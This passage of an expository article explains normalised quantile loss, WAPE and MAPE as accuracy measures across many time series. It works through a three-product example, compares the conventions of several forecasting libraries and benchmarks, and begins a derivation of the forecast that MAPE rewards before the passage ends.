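# Normalised quantile loss and MAPE as accuracy measures across many time series

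## Why one score for many series is hard to define

The normalised quantile loss and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) each summarise the accuracy of many forecasts in a single number. Both start from the gap between forecast and outcome, and both divide by the size of the things forecast, so the result is a proportion. But they divide at different points in the calculation, so the same forecasts can score well on one and poorly on the other.

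Organisations need a single score because few of them forecast only one thing. A retail chain may have to predict daily sales of more than 20,000 products for hundreds or thousands of stores, according to *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting. Electricity suppliers forecast for many meters, and website operators for many pages. To choose between two forecasting programs, or to notice that one has got worse, a company has to summarise perhaps millions of errors in a form it can compare. Hewamalage and colleagues describe the evaluation of forecasting models as surprisingly complicated even when each forecast is a single number, and the choices they discuss include how to summarise errors across series.

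### Point forecasts and quantile forecasts

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a product's weekly sales. The textbook chapter *A simple example* uses 50 weeks of simulated demand for one product to forecast weeks 51 to 60. Those ten weeks are the forecast horizon, the period the forecast covers. The chapter's method, a weighted average that gives recent weeks more weight, forecasts 2752 units for every week of the horizon. A single number like this is a point forecast. The value that later occurs is the target, or actual.

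The forecast in that example stays flat over the ten weeks, but its uncertainty grows. By the chapter's formula, the standard deviation of the forecast error rises from about 467 units one week ahead to about 489 three weeks ahead. So even for one product, a score over the whole horizon mixes easier forecasts with harder ones.

A point forecast also leaves out how much demand varies, which a shopkeeper needs to know when deciding how much to stock. *Choice under uncertainty* describes a baker who expects to sell 500 bagels, with a standard deviation of 80. A bagel costs 10 cents to make and sells for $1.50, and the baker gives away any left at closing time. Baking 500 would leave some customers without bagels on about half of all days. An extra bagel earns $1.40 if it sells and loses 10 cents if it doesn't, so it is worth baking until the chance of leaving it unsold reaches 1.40 / (1.40 +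 0.10), or about 93%. If demand follows a bell curve, the baker should make about 620 bagels.

The figure 618 is a quantile forecast, a number that the target should fall below with a stated probability, here 0.93. A forecaster can issue several quantile forecasts for the same day. AWS's *Evaluating Predictor Accuracy*, the documentation for Amazon's forecasting service, gives the default levels as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, named P10, P50 and P90. The 0.5-quantile is the median and often serves as the point forecast. The 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles enclose a range that should contain the target 80% of the time.

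High quantiles matter in retail because, as AWS notes, running out of stock often costs more than holding too much. The definition of a quantile forecast is easy to reverse. AWS does so once, writing that a forecast at the 0.65 quantile lies below the observed value 65% of the time, when it should lie above the observed value that often.

### Three products as a running example

The table gives two days of sales for three invented products from one shop, with two forecasts for each day. Every later calculation uses these numbers.

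| Series | Day | Target | Median forecast | 0.9-quantile forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1000 | 900 | 1100 |
| A | 2 | 1200 | 1260 | 1400 |
| B | 1 | 100 | 90 | 105 |
| B | 2 | 80 | 88 | 75 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Product A is a bestseller, B sells moderately and C hardly sells at all. On day 2, the median forecast for B is 88 and the 0.9-quantile forecast is 75. These forecasts contradict each other, because sales cannot have a 90% chance of staying below 75 but only a 50% chance of staying below 88. A higher quantile should never be below a lower one, but models that estimate each quantile separately can produce such crossings. The example keeps this one because the quantile loss scores each quantile forecast separately and does not check their order.

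### The error of one forecast

The simplest measure for a point forecast is the absolute error, the distance between forecast and target. *Error measures*, a later chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of a demand of 8 units, for which forecasts of 10 and 6 both have an absolute error of 2. The signs have to be dropped before the errors are added, because +2 and −2 would otherwise cancel and the two wrong forecasts would together appear perfect.

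The absolute error is the wrong yardstick for a 0.9-quantile forecast. Such a forecast should exceed the target nine times out of ten, so landing above it is no sign of failure, while landing below it should be rare. The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, therefore treats the two directions differently. For a target y and a forecast f of the q-quantile it is

2 · max{ q(y − f), (1 − q)(f − y) }.

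Unless the forecast is exactly right, one of the two terms inside the brackets is positive and the other is negative, and the maximum is the positive one. The first term is positive when the forecast is too low, and the second when it is too high. Product B shows both cases at q = 0.9. On day 2 the target was 80 and the forecast 75, so the first term is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, the second is 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, and the loss is 2 × 4.5 = 9. On day 1 the target was 100 and the forecast 105, so the first term is −4.5, the second is 0.5, and the loss is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

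At the 0.9 quantile, a forecast that is too low therefore adds nine times as much to the loss as one that is too high by the same amount. The ratio matches a shop that loses nine times as much money on each missing unit as on each surplus unit; for the baker the ratio is fourteen to one. Always guessing high does not avoid a large loss, because the smaller penalty still grows with the distance. For example, a 0.9-quantile forecast of 1000 for product B on day 1 would have had a loss of 180. Over many days, the average loss is lowest for a forecast at the true quantile.

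At q = 0.5, both directions are weighted equally, so a miss of 5 units either way gives a loss of 2 × 0.5 × 5 = 5, the same as the absolute error. The factor 2 is there to make them match, but not everyone includes it. The open-source forecasting library AutoGluon includes it in *Forecasting Time Series*, and so does *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors* (2024). The Python library `scores` omits it on its page *Quantile Loss (Quantile Score)*, and the two losses for product B would then be 4.5 and 0.5. Both versions rank forecasts identically, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other can mislead, because the missing 2 may account for half or more of the apparent gap.

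The quantile loss is much older than these libraries. Kolassa (2023), in *Minitutorial*, traces it back at least to Koenker and Bassett, who popularised it in 1978 for quantile regression, which estimates quantiles instead of averages.

### Why a plain average fails

Averaging the forecast errors works well enough for a single series. If one method misses product A by 15 units on average and another by 10, the second is better on that product.

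An average error means little across series of very different sizes. *Error measures* gives the example of an average error of 15 units, which is excellent where demand is about 2000 and poor where it is about 30. In the running example, the median forecasts for product A miss by 100 and 60 units and those for product C by 1 and 2, so a plain average of all the errors mostly reflects product A. Doubling or removing both errors on product C would barely change the average, even though the forecast for C on day 2 was three times the actual sales. Yet a slow-moving product may matter as much to the business as a fast-moving one, or more.

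An average of raw errors also depends on the units chosen for each series. Suppose product C is a drink and the shop counts it in cases of 24. If the shop starts counting single bottles, the errors on C grow from 1 and 2 to 24 and 48, and C has much more weight in the average, though neither the forecasts nor the sales have changed. When series measure unrelated things, such as electricity in kilowatt-hours and visits to a web page, there is no natural common unit, so the choice is arbitrary.

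Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, warned that series with large numbers might dominate comparisons between methods. They remarked that few forecasters in the early 1980s appreciated the need for measures without units, citing a 1982 survey in which Carbone and Armstrong asked 145 forecasting experts which measures they preferred for general comparisons of methods. Practitioners most often chose the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. It has the same units as the data, and squaring gives large errors even more weight.

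### Two places to divide

The remedy is to divide the errors by some measure of size, and there are two places in the calculation to do it.

One option is to normalise at the end, by dividing the sum of all errors across series and days by the sum of all targets. This ratio of sums is called a pooled score, and it expresses total error as a share of total volume. The series should share a unit because their errors are added in the original units, and a total that mixes kilowatt-hours with page visits is meaningless even before the division.

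The other option is to divide at the start, turning each error into a fraction of its own target, and then average the fractions. This is a mean of ratios. The units cancel within each fraction, so electricity and page visits can go into one average. The drawback is that this method divides by every target, including the tiny ones, and a target of zero makes the fraction undefined.

A ratio of sums and a mean of ratios agree when all the targets are equal. Otherwise they weight the same errors differently. As *Error measures* points out for the case where all targets are positive, a ratio of sums is the average of the individual ratios of error to target, with each ratio weighted by its target. A mean of ratios is an average of the raw errors, with each error weighted by one over its target. For example, a miss of two units against a target of 1 counts the same as a miss of two units against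 a target of 1000 in a ratio of sums, but a thousand times as much in a mean of ratios.

The right weighting depends on what the forecasts are for. A warehouse manager who must fit everything the chain sells onto lorries cares about total units, which a ratio of sums measures. A supplier of spare parts who needs forecasts for rare parts to be about as good as those for common ones would learn little from a score dominated by the common parts. AutoGluon sorts its measures by whether users care more about accurately predicting series with large values.

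The normalised quantile loss divides the sum of quantile losses by the sum of absolute targets. MAPE divides each absolute error of a point forecast by the absolute target, then averages the ratios. The two measures therefore differ both in where the division happens and in whether they score quantile forecasts or a single point forecast. The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) separates these two differences. It is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute targets, so it differs from MAPE only in where the division happens, and it equals the normalised quantile loss at q = 0.5.

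### Where the two measures come from

MAPE is a business forecasting measure, and its appeal is that a manager can understand "12% off" without knowing how much the product sells. *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting*, a chapter for business forecasters, contrasts such percentage measures with measures in the original units of the data. MAPE was the main measure of the M-competition, a large comparison of forecasting methods that Makridakis and colleagues published in 1982. Most textbooks recommended it by the time Hyndman and Koehler wrote *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006), but they advised against it, chiefly because it is infinite or undefined when the data contain zeros.

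The normalised quantile loss grew out of research on retail forecasting at a much larger scale, where zeros are common and stock decisions require quantiles. Seeger, Salinas and Flunkert (2016), in *Bayesian Intermittent Demand Forecasting for Large Inventories*, forecast demand for a large e-commerce platform, with special attention to products that sell in occasional bursts with no sales in between. Machine-learning papers adopted the measure as ρ-risk, where ρ is the quantile level. *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors* reports it at 0.5 and 0.9, following Salinas and colleagues. Autopilot, Amazon's automated model-building tool, uses the normalised loss averaged over several quantiles as its default measure for time-series forecasts.

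## Computing the two measures step by step

Both measures start from a target y and a forecast f for every series and every time step. With Σ for the sum over all series and steps, and n for the number of forecasts in that sum, the formulas are

wQL at level q = Σ 2 · max{ q(y − f), (1 − q)(f − y) } / Σ |y|

WAPE = Σ |y − f| / Σ |y|

MAPE = (1/n) · Σ ( |y − f| / |y| )

In the wQL formula, f is a forecast of the q-quantile. WAPE and MAPE take a point forecast, and the calculations here use the median. The absolute value bars around y in the denominators matter only when y can be negative, as with temperatures or net sales in a week with many returns.

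### Six forecasts, scored three ways

The table shows the calculations for the running example. The absolute and percentage errors are for the median forecasts, and the last column is for the 0.9-quantile forecasts.

| Series | Day | Target | Absolute error | Percentage error | Quantile loss at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1000 | 100 | 10% | 20 |
| A | 2 | 1200 | 60 | 5% | 40 |
| B | 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
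| B | 2 | 80 | 8 | 10% | 9 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% | 0.8 |
| Sum | | 2385 | 181 | 260% | 71.2 |

WAPE, which equals the wQL at 0.5, is 181 / 2385 = 7.6%. The wQL at 0.9 is 71.2 / 2385 = 3.0%, so the average wQL over the two levels is 5.3%. MAPE is 260% / 6 = 43.3%, almost six times the WAPE of the same median forecasts.

Most of the difference comes from one forecast. On day 2 the shop sold one unit of product C against a forecast of three, and that 200% error makes up 77% of the MAPE. In the WAPE it counts for 2 of 181 units, about 1%. Product A supplies 160 of those 181 units, or 88%, so the WAPE mostly measures forecast accuracy for the bestseller.

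Most of the wQL at 0.9 also comes from product A, which contributes 60 of the total loss of 71.2. The largest loss outside A comes from B on day 2, where the forecast of 75 was five units too low. This adds 9 to the total, as much as an over-forecast of 45 units would.

Quantile losses get smaller towards the outer levels even for a perfect forecaster, so 3.0% against 7.6% does not show that the shop forecasts high quantiles better than medians. When outcomes follow a bell curve, the expected loss of the true q-quantile is 2σφ(z), where σ is the standard deviation, z is the distance of the quantile from the mean in standard deviations, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. For the baker who expects to sell 500 bagels with a standard deviation of 80, a forecaster who knows that distribution exactly will, over many days, have a wQL of 12.8% at the median and 5.6% at the 0.9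 quantile. A wQL is therefore useful only when compared with another wQL for the same level and the same targets.

Another option is to compute a WAPE for each series and average the results, which falls between pooling all the errors and dividing each one separately. Product A has a WAPE of 160 / 2200 = 7.3%, B has 18 / 180 = 10% and C has 3 / 5 = 60%, so the average is 25.8%. Each product now counts equally, but the two days within a product are still pooled, which reduces the effect of C's second day. Some software reports this average as WAPE.

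MAPE can also be averaged in two ways. Averaging all six percentage errors gives 43.3%, and so does averaging the three products' own MAPEs, because every product has two forecasts. The results can differ when products have unequal numbers of forecasts. If the record of C's first day were missing, the five remaining percentage errors would average 47%, while the three products' MAPEs would average 72.5%.

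### WAPE as a weighted MAPE

A short derivation shows where the gap between 7.6% and 43.3% comes from. Write p for the percentage error |y − f| / |y| of one forecast. Provided that y is not zero, the absolute error is then |y| · p, and substituting this into the WAPE gives

WAPE = Σ ( |y| · p ) / Σ |y| = Σ w · p, with w = |y| / Σ |y|.

The weights w add up to 1, so WAPE is a weighted average of the percentage errors, and MAPE is the same average with every weight equal to 1/n. Kolassa and Schütz (2007) explained in *Advantages of the MAD/Mean ratio over the MAPE* that the single-series version of WAPE, which divides the mean absolute deviation (MAD) by the mean of the targets, can be viewed as a weighted alternative to MAPE. Forecasters had proposed this ratio as a substitute for MAPE on intermittent demand, meaning series with many zeros.

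In the running example, the two days of product A have weights of 41.9% and 50.3% in the WAPE. The second day of product C has a weight of 0.04%, so its 200% error adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. In the MAPE, that day has a weight of one sixth, so the same error adds 33.3 percentage points.

The same algebra gives the size of the gap directly. The average of a product of two quantities equals the product of their averages plus their covariance, a measure of whether they rise and fall together. Applied to |y| and p, this gives

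WAPE = MAPE + cov(|y|, p) / mean(|y|).

When percentage errors are larger on small targets, the covariance is negative and WAPE is below MAPE. Here the mean target is 397.5 and the covariance is −142.1, so the correction is −35.7 points, and 43.3 − 35.7 = 7.6. If a model forecasts ordinary weeks well but misses the Christmas peak, its worst percentage errors are on its largest targets, and its WAPE will exceed its MAPE. Comparing the two measures for the same point forecasts therefore shows whether the larger percentage errors are mainly on small or large targets, even without access to the individual series.

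The identity also holds for the quantile loss. Dividing each loss in the last column of the table by its own target gives ratios of 2%, 3.3%, 1%, 11.3%, 10% and 80%. Their plain average is 17.9%, and their average weighted by the targets is the wQL of 3.0%. The wQL is therefore insensitive to small series because of pooling, not because it uses quantile forecasts. A quantile loss averaged the way MAPE is would be sensitive to small series too.

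### What one unit of error is worth

The weights also determine how much improving a given forecast lowers each measure. One unit of absolute error adds 1 / Σ|y| to the WAPE, whichever series it belongs to. It adds 1 / (n|y|) to the MAPE, an amount that depends on the target value.

Suppose the shop can improve one forecast by two units. Cutting the error on C's second day from 2 to 0 lowers the MAPE from 43.3% to 10.0%. Cutting the error on A's first day from 100 to 98 lowers the MAPE from 43.33% to 43.30%. Either change lowers the WAPE from 7.59% to 7.51%.

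The weights matter most when software uses the measure to choose or tune a model, because tuning will favour improvements on the days where reducing the error by one unit lowers the measure most. With MAPE, those are the few days with the smallest targets.

For the wQL at 0.9, the effect of a unit of error also depends on its direction. In the running example, a unit of under-forecast adds 1.8 / 2385, or 0.075 percentage points, and a unit of over-forecast adds 0.2 / 2385, or 0.008 points. These amounts are still the same for every product.

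### From retail stock to forecasting benchmarks

The wQL comes from retail forecasting. Seeger and colleagues used it in 2016 to evaluate a demand model that outperformed competing approaches on the fast- and medium-selling items of large sales datasets. Two of them, Salinas and Flunkert, then developed DeepAR with Gasthaus (2017), a neural network that learns one model from many related series. *DeepAR* used the measure under the name ρ-risk and reported it at the 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles, always relative to the strongest previously published method. On roughly 535,000 series of weekly Amazon sales, that method was the 2016 model.

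The paper also uses the normalised deviation (ND), which is the WAPE of the predicted median. On the hourly electricity consumption of 370 customers, DeepAR had an ND of 0.07, compared with 0.16 for a method based on matrix factorisation.

All three DeepAR authors also helped write GluonTS, an open-source library for building and testing forecasting models. In *GluonTS*, Alexandrov, Benidis and colleagues (2019) describe an evaluator that computes the weighted quantile loss (wQL) and a weighted MAPE over a whole dataset, and they note that such aggregates are useful for tuning models automatically. Measures built into tools tend to spread, and by 2025 forecasting benchmarks more commonly used wQL than the scaled quantile loss (SQL), according to *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025). *fev-bench* nevertheless uses SQL as its main probabilistic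 measure and reports wQL and WAPE in a supplement.

wQL is still in use. Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *WHATIF-BENCH*, made it the primary metric of a benchmark for predicting how simulated data centres, power grids, roads and water networks respond to a change in conditions. *TimeRSI* (2026) reports wQL and WAPE on fev-bench for a system that deploys pretrained forecasting models. Le Naour, Nabil and Petralia (2026), in *TS-ICL*, used a normalised absolute error and the CRPS, a close relative of the average wQL, to score a model that fills gaps in time series.

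### A misprint in the DeepAR preprint

Many readers learn ρ-risk from the DeepAR preprint, and the loss printed in its supplement has its weights the wrong way round. With Z for the target and Ẑ for the forecast of its ρ-quantile, the printed loss is

2(Ẑ − Z) · ( ρ · I[Ẑ > Z] − (1 − ρ) · I[Ẑ ≤ Z] ),

where I[·] is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. When the forecast is too high, the loss is 2ρ(Ẑ − Z). When it is too low, the loss is 2(1 − ρ)(Z − Ẑ). At ρ = 0.9 this makes over-forecasting nine times as expensive as under-forecasting, and a 0.9-quantile forecast needs the reverse.

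The target for product A's first day was 1000. At the 0.9 quantile, the correct loss is 20 for a forecast of 1100 and 180 for a forecast of 900. The printed formula swaps these two losses. Over all six forecasts, it gives a normalised loss of 560.8 / 2385 = 23.5% instead of the correct 3.0%.

Minimising the printed formula would also give the wrong quantile. Raising the forecast slightly adds 2ρ per unit to the loss when the outcome is below the forecast and subtracts 2(1 − ρ) per unit when it is above. If F is the probability of an outcome below the forecast, the two effects balance when ρF = (1 − ρ)(1 − F), which simplifies to F = 1 − ρ. The best forecast for "0.9-risk" would therefore be the 0.1-quantile. Swapping ρ and 1 − ρ inside the brackets corrects the formula, so that the effects balance at F = ρ.

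This is very probably a typesetting error. Salinas and colleagues use ρ in the ordinary sense elsewhere in the preprint, and they check the calibration of their forecasts by counting how often the predicted percentile exceeds the true value. This can't be confirmed from the published risks, because they are all ratios to a baseline and don't show the original sizes. The two versions are identical at ρ = 0.5, so testing an implementation only on the median would miss the error. A better test is to score two forecasts at q = 0.9, one too low and one too high by the same amount, and check that the low one has nine times the loss.

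### Conventions that multiply every score

Two teams can both put the weights in the right place and still publish different scores for the same forecasts. The mildest differences in calculation multiply every score by a constant, which does not change the rankings.

The factor 2 is one of these. Without it, the average wQL of the running example over the levels 0.5 and 0.9 drops from 5.3% to 2.6%. PyTorch Forecasting's *Source code for pytorch_forecasting.metrics.quantile* omits the factor, and so do Ashok and colleagues. AutoGluon includes it in the built-in measures, but the custom quantile loss example in its documentation calls a scikit-learn function that leaves it out, so a user who copies the example gets half of the library's own mean quantile loss. The quickest way to identify the version is to compute the measure at q = 0.5, where it equals the WAPE of the median forecasts if the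 factor is included. AWS states this equality for Amazon Forecast.

Another choice is whether to add up the losses at the different quantile levels or average them. In the example, the sum over the two levels is 10.6% and the mean is 5.3%. The documentation of AutoGluon, a widely used library, gives a formula for wQL that sums over the quantile levels without dividing by their number, but the source code takes the mean over levels and then multiplies by 2. With the library's nine default levels, the printed formula gives nine times the number that the library returns. The formula for SQL in Shchur and colleagues' paper also leaves the sum undivided, while the code of fev, the library behind their benchmark, takes the mean. *TimeRSI* explicitly includes the division by the number of levels in its formula.

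AutoGluon also multiplies its error measures by −1, so that a higher score is always better. A wQL of 5.3% appears there as −0.053.

### Conventions that can change the ranking

Other choices change which forecasts count and how much, so they can change how models rank. The most visible is the set of quantile levels. DeepAR reported 0.5 and 0.9 separately, AWS averages over 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, PyTorch Forecasting has seven default levels from 0.02 to 0.98, and AutoGluon has nine from 0.1 to 0.9. A model with excellent medians and inaccurate high quantiles will do better on AutoGluon's evenly spaced levels than on AWS's, where the outer levels make up two thirds of the average.

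It is harder to see how a wQL was pooled. A single value may cover all series, steps and test periods, or it may be an average of several smaller ratios. Analysts often test a model on several successive periods, called windows. Amazon Forecast and fev-bench both average each measure over the windows, and fev-bench uses up to 20 of them for its smaller datasets. If the two days of the running example were two windows, the WAPE would be 10.1% for the first and 5.5% for the second, and their average would be 7.8%, compared with 7.6% when pooled. The difference is small because the two days have similar totals. A toy shop sells far more in December than in June, but averaging one window from each month would give both months equal weight.

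Averaging over variables can have a far larger effect. Some forecasting tasks have several target columns, which the model predicts together. According to AutoGluon's *Metrics*, the documentation of the fev library, fev computes each measure separately for each column and then averages the results. For measures such as WAPE, this gives a different result from pooling the columns. For products A, B and C, fev would return a WAPE of 7.6% if the shop stored them as three separate series, but 25.8% if it stored them as three columns of one series.

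One fev-bench task covers 51 macroeconomic indicators. The library scores each column separately and averages the results, because a pooled sum of the indicators' errors would have no meaning. In the same benchmark, the 30,490 product series of the M5 retail data form a single column, so the library pools them. WQL therefore means a pooled score on the M5 task and an average of 51 separate scores on the macroeconomic task.

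The GluonTS evaluator returns a table of measures for each item, along with aggregates for the whole dataset. Alexandrov and colleagues use the table to draw histograms of the errors, which is a good way to check whether a few items account for most of the error. Averaging a column of the table gives each item equal weight, so the result may not match the aggregate.

### Missing targets

AutoGluon and fev skip missing values in both the errors and the targets. Suppose the sales of product A on day 2 were never recorded. Skipping that value leaves a total absolute error of 121 units and a total target of 1185, so the WAPE is 10.2%. Amazon Forecast instead excludes an item from any test window that contains filled-in values for it. Without product A, the WAPE is 21 / 185 = 11.4%.

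Filling the gap with a zero and treating it as a real observation is dangerous. The forecast of 1260 units would then appear to be wrong by 1260 units, and the WAPE would be 1381 / 1185 = 117%.

Deciding which observations are missing takes knowledge of the business. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, treats a zero as a valid observation only when the outlet was open and reporting in full. It labels closed outlets, incomplete data feeds and stockouts separately. Stockouts are the hardest case because the recorded sales are real but understate demand, so a forecast that got demand right would look too high. Salinas and colleagues left out their experiments with missing observations, explaining that a proper evaluation would need adjusted measures that are hard to compare between studies.

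### Scoring totals over a span

The original ρ-risk differs from most later versions in what it treats as the target. A retailer who places an order today receives the goods after some weeks and must live off them until the next delivery. The quantity that matters is total demand over that stretch. DeepAR's authors therefore chose a lead time L and a span S, added up each item's sales over the S steps that begin L steps after the forecast, and compared this total with a quantile forecast of the total. (The sum printed in their supplement runs one step too far. For the car-parts data, a span of eight months would need a ninth month, and the test period has only eight.)

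Adding up the 0.9-quantiles of the single weeks does not give the 0.9-quantile of the total, because the weeks are unlikely to all be unusually high at once. DeepAR instead simulates many possible futures, called sample paths, sums each path over the span, and takes the quantile of those sums. The score for the span therefore also depends on whether the forecast gets the connection between weeks right, which single-step scores cannot detect. Salinas and colleagues tested this by shuffling the simulated values within each time step, which destroys the links between weeks but leaves the forecast and score for each single week unchanged. Over a longer span, the forecasts became less well calibrated and the 0.9-risk rose by 10%.

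Forecasts of totals usually have smaller relative errors than forecasts of single steps, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The sum of the shop's two daily median forecasts only roughly approximates the median of the two-day total. If the shop used that sum as its forecast, the errors would be 40 units for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and the WAPE would be 43 / 2385 = 1.8%, compared with 7.6% for single days.

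The choice of span can also affect how large a new method's improvement looks. On the large Amazon dataset, DeepAR's 0.5-risk was 41% below the baseline's for total sales in the first two weeks, but its average single-week 0.5-risk over 33 weeks was 2% below.

AWS describes WAPE in words as the error between the sum of the observed values and the sum of the predicted values. Read literally, this compares 2385 with 2344 and gives 1.7%, because errors of opposite sign cancel, even between products. The formula AWS shows next to the description takes the absolute error of each forecast before summing, and gives 7.6%.

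Amazon Forecast used to label its WAPE as MAPE, so an old report with a "MAPE" of 8% may well describe forecasts whose true MAPE was 40%. The service also used to compute WAPE from the median forecast. It now uses the mean, so its WAPE no longer equals the wQL at 0.5.

The table compares how five sources define the wQL or its parent, ρ-risk.

| Source | Factor 2 | Several quantile levels | What one ratio pools |
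|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas and colleagues (DeepAR) | yes, with the weights swapped in print | one score per level | all items, for one span of steps |
| AWS (Amazon Forecast) | yes | mean of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 by default | all items and steps in a window; then a mean over windows |
| AutoGluon | yes | printed as a sum, coded as a mean; nine levels by default | all series and steps |
| Shchur and colleagues (fev-bench) | yes | coded as a mean over nine levels | all series and steps for one target column and window; then a mean over both |
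| Ashok and colleagues (WhatIf-Bench) | no | mean over the levels | one task |

### Averaging over levels and the CRPS

Averaging the quantile loss over many levels has a justification beyond convenience. A forecaster who supplies every quantile has in effect supplied a whole probability distribution, and statisticians have a standard score for those, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most x. For an outcome y,

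CRPS = ∫ ( F(x) − I[x ≥ y] )² dx.

The indicator is the curve that a forecaster with perfect foresight would have drawn, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. The CRPS measures the squared gap between that curve and the forecast one. It has a second form, equal to the first:

CRPS = ∫ 2 · max{ q(y − f), (1 − q)(f − y) } dq, for q from 0 to 1,

where f is the forecast of the q-quantile. The CRPS is thus the average quantile loss over all levels, and a mean over a few levels approximates it. The equality holds only with the factor 2 and with a mean instead of a sum, which is the best argument for both conventions. The average wQL, in turn, approximates the total CRPS of all forecasts divided by the total of the absolute targets.

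For a point forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error. The mean quantile loss also equals the absolute error if a forecaster repeats one number at all nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, because the weights for a miss in either direction average 0.5. A point forecast therefore has a wQL equal to its WAPE, and a good spread of quantiles gives a lower wQL.

Ashok and colleagues, for example, score each model by skill, the percentage by which its error is lower than that of a naive forecast that repeats the last observed value. They asked the large language models only for medians, because prompting for many quantiles led to overlong and badly formatted answers, so Claude Opus 4.8 has the same skill, 72.5%, on wQL and WAPE. The forecasting model t0-gamma outputs nine quantiles and has a skill of 58.4% on WAPE and 64.5% on wQL. It trails Claude by 14 points on WAPE, which scores only the medians,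 and by 8 points on wQL, which also scores the other quantiles. Ashok and colleagues acknowledge that the wQL comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage.

The accuracy of the approximation to the CRPS depends on the grid. In the baker's example, the CRPS can be computed exactly because the demand distribution is known. The next table gives the average wQL, including the factor 2, for a forecaster who predicts every quantile of bagel demand perfectly.

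| Quantile levels | Average wQL of the perfect forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 8.0% |
| 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 | 9.9% |
| 0.02, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.98 | 6.8% |
| 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 | 9.1% |
| all levels (CRPS) | 9.0% |

The forecasts are identical in every row. Averaging over nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 overestimates the CRPS because it leaves out both tails, where the losses are smallest. Averaging over three levels underestimates it because two of the three lie far out in the tails. The seven default levels in PyTorch Forecasting are concentrated even more in the tails. Ten levels at the midpoints of ten equal slices of probability come very close, so that grid is the better choice for estimating the CRPS itself. For a perfect forecaster, the average wQL on AWS's three levels differs from the average on AutoGluon's nine by about a quarter, which is more than many published improvements.

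A grid that stops at 0.9 also doesn't measure accuracy at higher quantiles. Two forecasts that agree on all nine levels get the same score even if one puts the 0.99-quantile of bagel sales at 686 and the other puts it at 2000. Their CRPS would differ, though only slightly, because levels above 0.9 make up a tenth of the range it averages over. The number of bagels the baker should bake is the 0.93-quantile, which is above the grid, so testing it takes a separate wQL at q = 0.93.

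## The forecast that each measure rewards

Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability of each sales level has to choose a single number to submit. Suppose a product sells 2 units on 40% of days and 10 units on the other 60%, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. A forecast of 10 is exactly right on most days. A forecast of 6.8, the mean, is never right but adds up to the correct total over a year. A forecast of 2 is right less often than a forecast of 10 and badly understates the total, yet it has the lowest expected MAPE.

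A forecast's expected score is the average of its scores over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Its average score over many days with these same probabilities approaches this number.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.4 | 4.8 | 48% |
| 6.8 (mean) | 15.4 | 3.8 | 115% |
| 10 (median) | 25.6 | 3.2 | 160% |

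Each column has its lowest value in a different row, although all three forecasts are based on the same knowledge. Gneiting, in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011), calls a score consistent for a summary of the distribution, such as the mean or a quantile, if reporting that summary always gives the lowest expected score. Squared error is consistent for the mean, and absolute error for the median.

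A simulation in the same paper shows what can go wrong when the score is not matched to the summary. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price on 100,000 successive days. The statistician knows the process that generates the prices and submits the true mean each day. The optimist always submits 5 and the pessimist always submits 0.05. Yet the pessimist has a slightly lower mean absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97) and a MAPE about one-eighteenth as large. The statistician does best only on squared error, which rewards forecasting the mean. Gneiting therefore wants organisers either to announce the score in advance or to ask for a named summary and use a score that is consistent for it.

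### The quantile loss rewards the stated quantile

The balancing argument from DeepAR's misprinted formula also works for the correct quantile loss. Let F(f) be the probability that the outcome falls below a forecast f, and raise the forecast by a small amount h. The loss grows by 2(1 − q)h if the outcome is below f and shrinks by 2qh if it is above. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

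expected change = 2h · [ (1 − q)F(f) − q(1 − F(f)) ] = 2h · [ F(f) − q ].

Raising the forecast lowers the expected loss while F(f) is below q and increases it once F(f) is above q. The loss is lowest where F(f) = q, so the best forecast is the q-quantile. If F jumps past q at a single value, that value is the best forecast. In the example, the chance of selling at most 2 units is 0.4, so the best forecast is 2 for every level below 0.4 and 10 for every level above it.

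The derivation does not depend on the shape of the distribution. At q = 0.5 the loss is the absolute error, so the median minimises it. When the losses are summed over many series and days, each forecast affects only its own term, so the best forecast for each product on each day is that product's quantile for that day.

Dividing the sum by a constant would not change which forecasts minimise it. The wQL and WAPE instead divide it by the total of the actual targets, which is unknown when the forecasts are made, and this can shift the best forecasts. The effect hardly matters for large pools of independent targets, but it can be large for very small pools, as a calculation at the end of this section shows.

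### MAPE rewards the (−1)-median

For MAPE, the division happens inside the average, so each error has a weight that depends on the outcome. Write Y for the uncertain outcome, assume it is always positive, and let p(y) be its probability density, the curve whose area between two values gives the probability of an outcome between them. The expected percentage error of a forecast f is

E[ |Y − f| / Y ] = ∫ |y − f| · ( p(y) / y ) dy.

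The function p(y)/y is not a density, because its total area c = ∫ p(y)/y dy is generally not 1. Dividing by c turns it into one, g(y) = p(y) / (c·y), and the expected error becomes

E[ |Y − f| / Y ] = c · ∫ |y − f| g(y) dy.

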